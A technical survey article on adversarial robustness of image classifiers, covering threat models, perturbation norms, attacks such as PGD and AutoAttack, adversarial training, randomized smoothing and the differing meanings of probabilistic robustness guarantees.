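# Probabilistic guarantees of adversarial robustness and their cost in clean accuracy

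## Adversarial inputs, threat models and the measures of accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research concerns image classifiers, where an alteration too small for a person to notice can change an otherwise accurate network's answer. Some defences are training methods that make attacks fail more often. Others come with a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed, though the proof may hold only with a stated probability. Both kinds tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, though developers sometimes claim to have avoided this loss.

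A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers in the field often use three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs, usually in a thousand classes). They train the network on one part of a collection and measure its accuracy on another part, the test set.

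An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within some limit, so that the classifier misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph to fool GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

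Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the direction of each step using the gradient of the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They computed how the loss responds to each pixel and kept only the sign. They explained why this works by considering a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, where the average size of a weight is m. Moving every input by ε in its most harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. The effect grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a 224-by-224 colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a network can classify a noisy image correctly and still misclassify one with a chosen perturbation.

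### What a threat model has to state

An adversary who may do anything can defeat every classifier, for example by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the adversary wants, knows and may change, and how often it may try. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a robustness claim without a threat model is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. They divide the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST, the US standards institute, uses much the same categories in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025).

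*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, so resisting them is the stronger claim. In some applications, only one kind of error matters much. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and much less about harmless programs altered to look malicious.

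The adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where it has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where it can at most send inputs and read outputs. Research assumes white-box access by default. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Under this principle, a randomized defence may keep only its noise secret. It can draw fresh noise at each query if the adversary knows the distribution, but it can't rely on a fixed secret vector added to every output, because the adversary can recover the vector by subtraction.

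The number of attempts an adversary can make gets less attention than it should. A black-box adversary may face a limit on queries, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of the adversary's capability. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A proof that covers every allowed input holds against any number of tries, but repetition matters a lot when the guarantee is a probability. If each random try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is about 63%.

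The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives a general definition of an adversarial input as one that is admissible, lies within a set distance of the original, and produces the behaviour the adversary wants. For images, admissibility usually just means that pixel values stay in their legal range. Most of the argument is about the distance condition.

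### Norms and their scale

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation δ with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All images within a distance ε of the original form a ball around it. Pixel values conventionally run from 0 to 1, so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255.

To give a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can move one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. In general, a change of this size can move k pixels by 255/√k each.

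The usual perturbation limits on CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, describe quite different adversaries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit allows a single value to move by 127/255, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so neither ball contains the other. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ guarantee of only 0.5/√3072, or roughly 2.3/255. It therefore makes little sense to compare robustness figures in different norms.

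Neither ball describes a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but defend the norms by arguing that a model that fails against small ℓp changes (ℓp is the family containing both norms) will almost certainly fail against realistic adversaries too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors catch nearly all the images produced by a standard attack at 8/255, and calls that setting unrealistically strong. The finding is useful, but the attack it tested has no step for evading a detector. An adversary who knew of the detector would try to evade it as well as fool the classifier.

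### Three accuracies and the number they bracket

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy, which a defender would most like to know, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the perturbation set. It cannot usually be measured for a large network, because nobody can check every point. Random sampling is not a substitute, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), treats the chance of a random failure as worth measuring in itself. That chance is one of several quantities that "probability of robustness" can refer to.

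Two measurable quantities stand in for worst-case accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a specified attack. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly and proved to keep that label throughout the perturbation set. For one classifier, one test set and one perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

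An image fails the worst-case test if an attack finds an allowed perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. If the attack finds none, the image is counted as robust, although a stronger attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because every certified image is safe, but most methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an image that no allowed perturbation can break. When the proof relies on random sampling, as in randomized smoothing, the lower bound has a small chance of being wrong. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) groups assessment methods in the same way, with formal verification for lower bounds and adversarial testing for upper bounds.

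A model with a robust accuracy of 60% is therefore not necessarily more robust than a model with a certified accuracy of 50%. The first may have a worst-case accuracy of 45% and the second 58%.

### Searching for the worst case

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, moving the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation set if the step has left it. PGD needs usable gradients. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes no label, but it pushes the network's confidence so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction in which to step, so the network looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

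AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), is the standard answer. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size, halving it when too few steps raise the loss;
- the same procedure on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
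- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under all four attacks. Another model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

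The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, and repeats an old warning that in a test at one fixed radius, a failed attack can look like real robustness. Weakening the attack slightly also affects the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40, and reports accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum, and the RobustBench team invites attacks tailored to particular defences, because a defence can overfit to a fixed set of attacks.

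For a few models, the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks is close to the lower bound from formal proofs. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey had a clean accuracy of 98.38% and a reported robust accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy to 93.96%, and a formal proof shows that the true figure is at least 93.32%. This leaves a range of 0.64 points, or 64 images out of 10,000, and means the original attack overstated robust accuracy by at least 2.4 points.

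### Adversarial training

The most successful way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), gave it its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

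Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an input with the correct label y, S for the set of allowed perturbations and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst loss, averaged over the data. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images with PGD and then updates the network on the attacked versions. Ordinary training is the case where S contains only the zero perturbation.

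If the inner maximum were exact, a small loss on an input would guarantee robustness for that input, since no allowed perturbation could produce a higher loss. But PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good because, when they started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledged that this does not exclude an isolated point with a higher loss. They reported accuracy of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, and AutoAttack later measured only slightly lower accuracy, at 88.5% and 44.0%. These results are empirical, and adversarial training by itself does not certify robustness.

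### What "without loss of clean accuracy" asserts

The claim that a robust model loses no clean accuracy depends on at least four choices, and papers do not always state them.

The first is the baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 186 robust models from RobustBench and compares their clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary model, the median ordinary model, the median of the top ten, and an ordinary model of the same architecture. The size of the loss depends on the baseline, as the measurements in a later section show. Even the same-architecture comparison is often approximate, because *VanillaBench* found a direct match for only 90 of the 186 models and used a proxy for another 94. The comparison is less exact still if only one of the two models was trained on extra data.

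An early result shows how much the baseline can matter. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained an enlarged MNIST network adversarially and got an average test error of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the same network had an error of 1.14%, the original smaller network had 0.94%, and a competing method had 0.79%. Depending on which of these is the baseline, adversarial training improved clean accuracy by about 0.36, 0.16 or 0.01 percentage points.

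A measured loss of accuracy has a margin of error. Suppose an ordinary model and a robust model classify the same 10,000 test images. Only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number that only the ordinary model gets right and c the number that only the robust model gets right. The loss of accuracy is (b − c)/10,000, and when the loss is small its standard error is close to √(b + c)/10,000. If exactly one model is right on 4% of the images, then b + c = 400 and the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. The conventional 95% threshold is about twice that, so an observed loss below about 0.4 points, such as the 0.3 points when b = 215 and c = 185, is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

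Testing both models on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference in their accuracy. If two models with 95% accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.31 points. Using a small test set increases the error much more than using separate sets does. Cohen and colleagues certified a subsample of 500 ImageNet images. If two models disagree on 4% of 500 images, the standard error is 0.9 points, so a loss of 1.5 points could go undetected.

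Failing to detect a loss is also a weaker result than showing that there is none. With a standard error of 0.2 points, a true loss of 0.4 points would go undetected about half the time. An observed loss of 0.1 points gives a 95% interval from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 0.5, which supports only the claim that the loss is at most half a point. Careful researchers would set the tolerable margin beforehand and show that the whole interval lies within it.

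That interval covers only the variation that comes from which images are in the test set. Results also vary between training runs. The five runs behind the 0.782% average differed only in their random seed, and four had an error of 0.77% while the fifth had 0.83%. Classifiers that use randomness at prediction time add another source of variation. For one such defence, Croce and Hein found that clean accuracy varied across five runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is larger than many of the accuracy losses that people argue about.

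The third choice is how to count abstentions. A smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, may decline to answer when the vote is close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that their classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They use the strict convention for certified accuracy, which does not count abstentions as correct. With 100 copies they report a test accuracy of 65%. If that figure treats abstentions as errors, accuracy on the answered images alone was about 74%, nine points higher only because the denominator is smaller. A comparison with an ordinary network that always answers should use the lower figure.

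Finally, average accuracy over all test inputs can hide a large loss on one kind of input. In a test set with ten classes of 1,000 images each, a model that loses 4 points on one class and nothing on the others loses 0.4 points overall, right at the edge of what the paired test can detect. Within the affected class, the loss is 40 images in 1,000, which is easy to see when that class is measured separately. That class may be the one a malware detector or medical classifier was built to identify, so a claim of no loss needs accuracy figures for each class.

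## What a stated probability of robustness can refer to

"Robust with probability 99%" can mean at least five things, depending on what is random. The random element could be the test input, the perturbation, the samples used to compute a certificate, the noise that a classifier adds at each query, or the calibration data together with a future input. The meaning also depends on whether the adversary chooses the perturbation after the random draw, and can fit it to the outcome, or before, and needs one that works against many possible outcomes.

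In the formulas below, f is the classifier, x an input with correct label y, and S the perturbation set.

### The draw of the test input

Certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on the probability

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta\in S\big]$$

where the inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that even a deterministic certificate therefore leads to a probabilistic claim about the next input.

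Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. This means that a randomly chosen photograph has about a 49% chance of being fully protected against such changes, not that an attack on any given photograph fails 49% of the time. The adversary chooses the change after the photograph is drawn. If the photograph is certified, no change of that size will succeed, however long the adversary searches. If it isn't, the attack may succeed every time. The estimate is fairly rough, since 500 images give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

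Certified accuracy applies to inputs drawn at random, but some adversaries can choose their inputs. A malware author can write many versions of a program and submit whichever one the detector gets wrong. If certified accuracy is 99% and the author's 100 versions behave like independent draws from the test distribution, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them lacks a certificate.

### The draw of the perturbation

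Probabilistic robustness (PR) fixes the input and draws the perturbation at random, usually uniformly from the perturbation set:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(S)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

An input counts as probabilistically robust with tolerance ρ if PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. This definition assumes no adversary, so it suits sensor noise and similar random disturbances. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) adopts a measure of this kind because requiring correct classification under every possible noise value is often too strict when the noise is random. According to *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020), the worst-case robustness level never exceeds the probabilistic one, which tolerates some failures, and the two are equal when the tolerance is zero.

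A linear classifier shows how much they can differ. Its decision boundary is flat, and its inputs here have d = 3,072 dimensions, as CIFAR-10 images do. Suppose that a correctly classified input lies at distance m from the boundary and that the perturbation is uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius e. The label changes if the component of the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary moves the input more than m towards it, and the other components have no effect.

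Because the ball is symmetric, the perpendicular component has the same distribution as any single coordinate. Its mean is zero. The squared length of a random point in the ball averages e²d/(d+2), and the d coordinates share this equally, so the variance of each is

$$\frac{e^2}{d+2}$$

For d = 3,072, the standard deviation is e/√3074, or about 0.018e. With this many dimensions, a single coordinate is very close to normally distributed. A normal variable stays below 2.326 standard deviations 99% of the time, so an input with m = 0.042e keeps its label under 99% of random perturbations. To keep its label under all but one in a million, an input needs a margin of 4.753 standard deviations, or m = 0.086e.

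An adversary can move straight toward the boundary, so it has to cover only the distance m to change the input's label. That distance is 4.2% of its budget e for the input with 99% PR, and 8.6% for the input that fails once in a million random trials. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of e = 0.5, 4.2% is an ℓ2 length of 0.021, the same as changing 29 of the 3,072 values by one 8-bit step each.

Making random failures ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance to the boundary. An input halfway to full protection, with m = 0.5e, would fail under fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁰ random perturbations. It could not feasibly be distinguished by random sampling from an input with m = 0.2e, because failures are already far too rare to observe at that distance.

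Neural networks have curved boundaries, so these numbers do not carry over exactly, but Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024), in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, found a similar gap in trained networks. They trained a convolutional network on every pair of classes in three image collections and looked for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each correctly classified image. For each image that they managed to flip, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with two or five times the radius of that smallest attack. These are the median results over all pairs of classes, on test images:

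| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% |
| Correctly classified images that an attack flipped | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Of these, images that any of 2,000 random perturbations flipped, at twice the radius | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| The same, at five times the radius | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |

An attack could change the networks' predictions on nine in ten CIFAR-10 images. Yet more than 99.8% of those images kept the same prediction under all 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball twice as large as the attack needed. A developer who had tested only with noise would have concluded that these networks were stable. The next section takes up whether training for probabilistic robustness also helps against adversaries.

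### The defender's sampling error

The random sampling behind a randomized smoothing certificate can mislead the defender. The method counts the labels that the base classifier gives to noisy copies of an input, then converts the counts into a radius R(x). The stated probability is

$$\Pr_{\text{noise samples}}\big[\text{the certificate for } x \text{ is false}\big]\le\alpha$$

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) calls such certificates approximate, meaning that with probability 1 − α the method either returns a sound radius or abstains. The usual value of α is 0.001, which *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) also uses.

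A confidence of 99.9% in this sense is very different from a PR of 99.9%. The confidence reflects randomness in the defender's calculation, which is finished before the adversary attacks. If the certificate is true, no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's label, so even a million attempts would fail. If it is false, the adversary may find a perturbation that works every time.

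α has little effect on certified accuracy over a test set. Among 10,000 certificates with α = 0.001, at most ten should be false on average, which could inflate certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. But a defender who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 hold needs α = 10⁻⁷ for each. If a system reruns a failed certification with fresh noise until it succeeds, the chance of a false certificate can grow with every run. α also covers only sampling error. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the radius given by exact arithmetic from the one a program computes, which rounding can make unsound.

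### The classifier's own randomness

A defender can also add fresh noise to each query and return whatever label the network gives the noisy input. The adversary then has to choose its perturbation before the draw. With w standing for the classifier's random draw, its best chance of success on one query is

$$q=\max_{\delta\in S}\ \Pr_{w}\big[f_w(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, bound the average of q over inputs. They measure how far a perturbation moves the distribution of labels on an input by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and perturbed distributions give to any set of labels. If no allowed perturbation moves the distribution by more than ε, none can raise the error probability on any input by more than ε. Averaged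 over inputs, the error rate under attack is therefore at most the clean error rate plus ε.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an adversary limited to an ℓ2 change of a, Pinot and colleagues show that

$$\varepsilon = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the original and of the altered image. Whatever the network does with a noisy image, it can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the bound holds for any network.

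For a = 0.5, the bound allows an extra error of 68 percentage points at σ = 0.25, 38 points at σ = 0.5 and 20 points at σ = 1. Reducing it to one point would require a σ of about 20, many times the range of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report a clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 changes of 0.5. A classifier can also have a small ε and still be inaccurate. One that picks labels uniformly at random has ε = 0 but is wrong 90% of the time when there are ten equally common classes.

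The theorem limits the expected error of a single draw. An adversary who can resubmit the same altered input gets a new draw each time, and its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt (q) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
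| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

This is decisive whenever an attacker needs only one success, such as getting a malicious file past a filter. If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 1%, keeping the total risk below 5% means allowing at most five attempts.

The average q over inputs doesn't determine how many inputs an adversary can succeed on with repeated attempts. Suppose the average is 10%. If every input has q = 10%, an adversary with 50 attempts per input succeeds on 99.5% of them. If instead one input in ten always fails and the others never do, the adversary succeeds on 10% of inputs however often it tries. Pinot and colleagues' bound on the average is compatible with both cases.

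If a classifier returns its most probable label instead of a random one, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that the most probable label can't change if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2ε, since an attack can lower the top label's probability by at most ε and raise the runner-up's by at most ε. Randomized smoothing uses the same idea with a tighter bound.

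### Before or after the draw

Some work uses a random classifier but lets the adversary see which classifier it faces. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. They define probabilistic robustness as the probability of drawing a network that gives safe outputs on the whole set of allowed inputs. In the notation used here, when safe means correct, this is

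$$\Pr_{w}\big[f_w(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta\in S\big]$$

The words "for every δ" are now inside the probability, so the perturbation may depend on the weights. Suppose a defender answers each query with a network drawn at random from 100, and each network is fooled by exactly one perturbation, different for each network. An adversary who must choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds at most 1% of the time, so the defender can truthfully claim 99% robustness against any fixed perturbation. But Wicker and colleagues' probability is zero, because an adversary who sees the draw first always succeeds. If the defender instead takes a majority vote over all 100 networks, no perturbation works, because each fools at most one network.

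Wicker and colleagues use a separate property, decision robustness, for the combined decision. It requires the label with the highest average score over the weight distribution to be safe at every allowed input. They compute lower and upper bounds for both properties, and these bounds do not depend on a confidence level from sampling.

The term "probabilistic robustness" does not specify which of these a writer means. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* uses similar words for yet another source of randomness, the training process. In that paper, the adversary alters the training data, and the guarantee concerns whether the trained parameters stay within a safe set.

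### Calibration data and a future input

Some methods use a set of labelled inputs held back from training, the calibration data, to set a threshold or decide when to answer. Their guarantees may average over the choice of calibration data as well as the future input. Writing C for the calibration data and f_C for the resulting classifier, a marginal guarantee against an adversary says that

$$\Pr_{C,(x,y)}\big[f_C(x+\delta)\ne y\ \text{ for some } \delta\in S\big]\le t$$

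A marginal guarantee averages over random draws of the calibration set and the test input, with the adversary acting after both. But the user has only one calibration set, and the error rate on all future inputs depends on it. A marginal error rate of 5% could mean that every calibration set gives a classifier with a 5% error rate, or that one set in twenty gives a classifier that an adversary can always defeat while the rest give perfect ones. The guarantee only limits how often bad sets occur. For example, the chance of drawing one with an error rate of 50% or more is at most 10%. The guarantee also doesn't protect any particular kind of input. If 5% of inputs show tumours, a classifier may get every one of them wrong and still meet the 5% guarantee.

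A more informative guarantee gives the error rate and the confidence separately. *PROSAC* (2024) fixes an attack method and a perturbation limit, then tests the hypothesis that the model's error rate exceeds a chosen tolerance under some setting of the attack. The model passes if the test rejects this hypothesis at a chosen significance level. With a tolerance of 5% and a significance level of 1%, a model whose true error rate exceeds 5% under some setting has at most a 1% chance of passing. This is a confidence statement about robust accuracy against the tested attack only.

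### Guarantees for a whole input distribution

A robustness certificate for one image provides little information about other images. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust at every possible input, because some inputs lie right beside its decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by having the model abstain in a band between the classes, so that no two inputs within the chosen distance receive different labels. This guarantee involves no probability, but a model that always abstained would also satisfy it.

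Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, accept a small share of exceptions and restrict the promise to inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Confidence here means the top score after rescaling so that the scores for all labels are positive and sum to one. For a confidence threshold κ and a distance r, they want to bound

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{distance from } x \text{ to another label} < r\ \big|\ \text{confidence}(x)\ge\kappa\big]$$

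One way to bound the probability that a confident input is not robust is to draw a large random sample and record each input's confidence and its distance to the nearest input with another label. For any confidence threshold κ, let r be the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with confidence at least κ. If the sample is large enough, it very probably contains a member of every region of the form "confidence at least κ, distance below r" that has probability ε or more. The region for the chosen κ and r contains no sampled inputs, so its probability must then be below ε. Dividing ε by a lower bound on the share of inputs that reach the threshold gives an upper bound on the probability that an input with confidence at least κ is closer than r to an input with another label. The necessary sample size does not depend on the image size or the network, because the argument uses only two numbers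 per input.

In their experiments with an attack as the distance measure, Blohm and colleagues set ε to 0.0001 and the minimum share of confident inputs to 1%. The method then needs 989,534 images to guarantee, with 99% confidence in the whole procedure, that at most 1% of confident inputs are exceptions. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, about 46,000 images with no exceptions would show with the same confidence that the probability of an exception is below 0.0001. Most of the 989,534 images are needed because the guarantee holds for all thresholds at once. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) estimates only one overall failure rate to within a set error. By the standard inequality it uses, about 26,500 inputs are enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

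Blohm and colleagues checked their bounds on unseen test images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and 211 runs were consistent with the guarantee. Of the 80 runs that used a formal verifier, all on MNIST, 78 were consistent. The other 150 used the PGD attack, and 133 were consistent. Because PGD can overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, those runs support only a claim about robustness to PGD.

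The sample is also a problem, because the theorem needs 989,534 independent draws from the real distribution and CIFAR-10 doesn't have that many spare images. The researchers instead added Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove a version of the theorem that allows for a mismatch between the sampled and the real distribution, but its bound is very sensitive to the size of the mismatch. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is Λ, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ), where p is the minimum share of confident inputs. With their settings, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and at 0.01 there is no bound. The test results suggest that the method usually degrades much less than this, but the proof doesn't cover that finding.

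Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to inputs drawn from the distribution, before anyone alters them. High confidence on a new image proves little, because an adversary may have made the image to produce that confidence. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a confident mistake far from any decision boundary counts as robust.

Mu and Lim propose tower robustness, the probability that the prediction is correct when both the input and the perturbation are random. They fairly criticize existing measures as hard to interpret. A typical PR result is the number of inputs that pass a test, at some significance level, of whether the share of failing perturbations is below some tolerance, and few readers will keep the three levels apart. A single average over inputs and perturbations is easier to read and estimate, but it is just accuracy under random noise, so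 the linear example applies to it in full.

### What a complete statement names

A reader can interpret a probability of robustness only if the statement gives:

- the perturbation set, with its norm and radius, and what the adversary knows
- the random event behind the probability, and its distribution
- whether the adversary acts before or after that event and can see the outcome
- how many attempts the adversary has, and whether each one brings a fresh draw
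- the error rate and, separately, the confidence in it, with the sample size
- whether a proof or a failed attack established robustness
- which inputs the statement leaves out, and how it counts abstentions

Cohen and colleagues' method certified the correct label for 49% of 500 ImageNet test images, counting abstentions as failures. Each certificate covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, even if the adversary knows the model and the image and can search without limit. Sampling error makes any one certificate false with a probability of at most 0.1%, and the 49% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The certificates apply to the exact majority vote over noisy copies of an image. A deployed system estimates that vote from a finite number of copies, so its guarantee also has to include how often the estimate may be wrong.

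## Measuring and training robustness to random perturbations

The simplest way to estimate the probabilistic robustness (PR) of one image is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N perturbations from the stated distribution, classifies each perturbed image and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N).

Sampling works better for common failures than for rare ones. Estimating a failure probability p to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100/p draws, which is 10,000 for p = 1% and 100 million for p = one in a million. Showing only that p is below some limit takes fewer draws. If N draws produce no failure, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a limit of 1% requires 300 draws without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires three million. These counts are per image, and a test set may hold 10,000 images.

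Published figures often rest on far fewer draws. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) introduced ProbAcc(ρ), the share of test images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. On MNIST, they estimated it from 100 perturbations per image. With 100 draws and ρ = 0.01, an image passes if at most one draw fails. An image that fails on 2% of perturbations, twice the tolerance, still passes about 40% of such tests. Averages over a whole test set vary less, but 100 draws are too few to tell whether an image fails on one perturbation in a thousand or on none.

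### Reaching rare failures in stages

Stefan Webb and colleagues proposed an estimator that needs less computation in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 1951 paper. Webb and colleagues define the events by a gap s, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label. The classifier fails when s reaches zero.

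In a typical version of the method, the tester:

1. draws a population of random perturbations and computes s for each
2. keeps the tenth with the highest s, and takes the lowest s among them as a threshold
3. copies the survivors until the population is back to full size, then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold
4. repeats from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

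The random steps have to follow the original noise distribution, restricted to the region above the threshold. Each round then contributes a factor of about 0.1, and the estimated failure probability is the product of these factors, so a one-in-a-million failure takes six rounds. If the draws within a round were independent, a population of 5,400 would give a relative error of about 10%, using 32,400 draws in total instead of 100 million. The copies are correlated and each needs several steps to move away from its origin, so the actual number of draws is higher, but it is still far below 100 million.

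The method needs only the classifier's scores, but it depends on s rising gradually as inputs approach a failure. If failures occupy narrow regions and s rises only very close to them, the population can miss those regions, which makes the estimate too low. Later estimators are more efficient because they also use the network's gradients, but they still give estimates rather than proofs.

### Bounds from worst-case verifiers

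*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtains a proven bound without sampling. It builds on existing worst-case verifiers, such as CROWN and CNN-Cert, which bound the network's behaviour with linear functions. These verifiers compute a number b and a vector a such that, for every perturbation δ in the set, the correct label's lead over another label is at least b + a·δ. A worst-case certificate requires this expression to be positive for every δ in the set, whereas a probabilistic certificate needs only the probability that it is positive, which follows in closed form from the distribution of δ.

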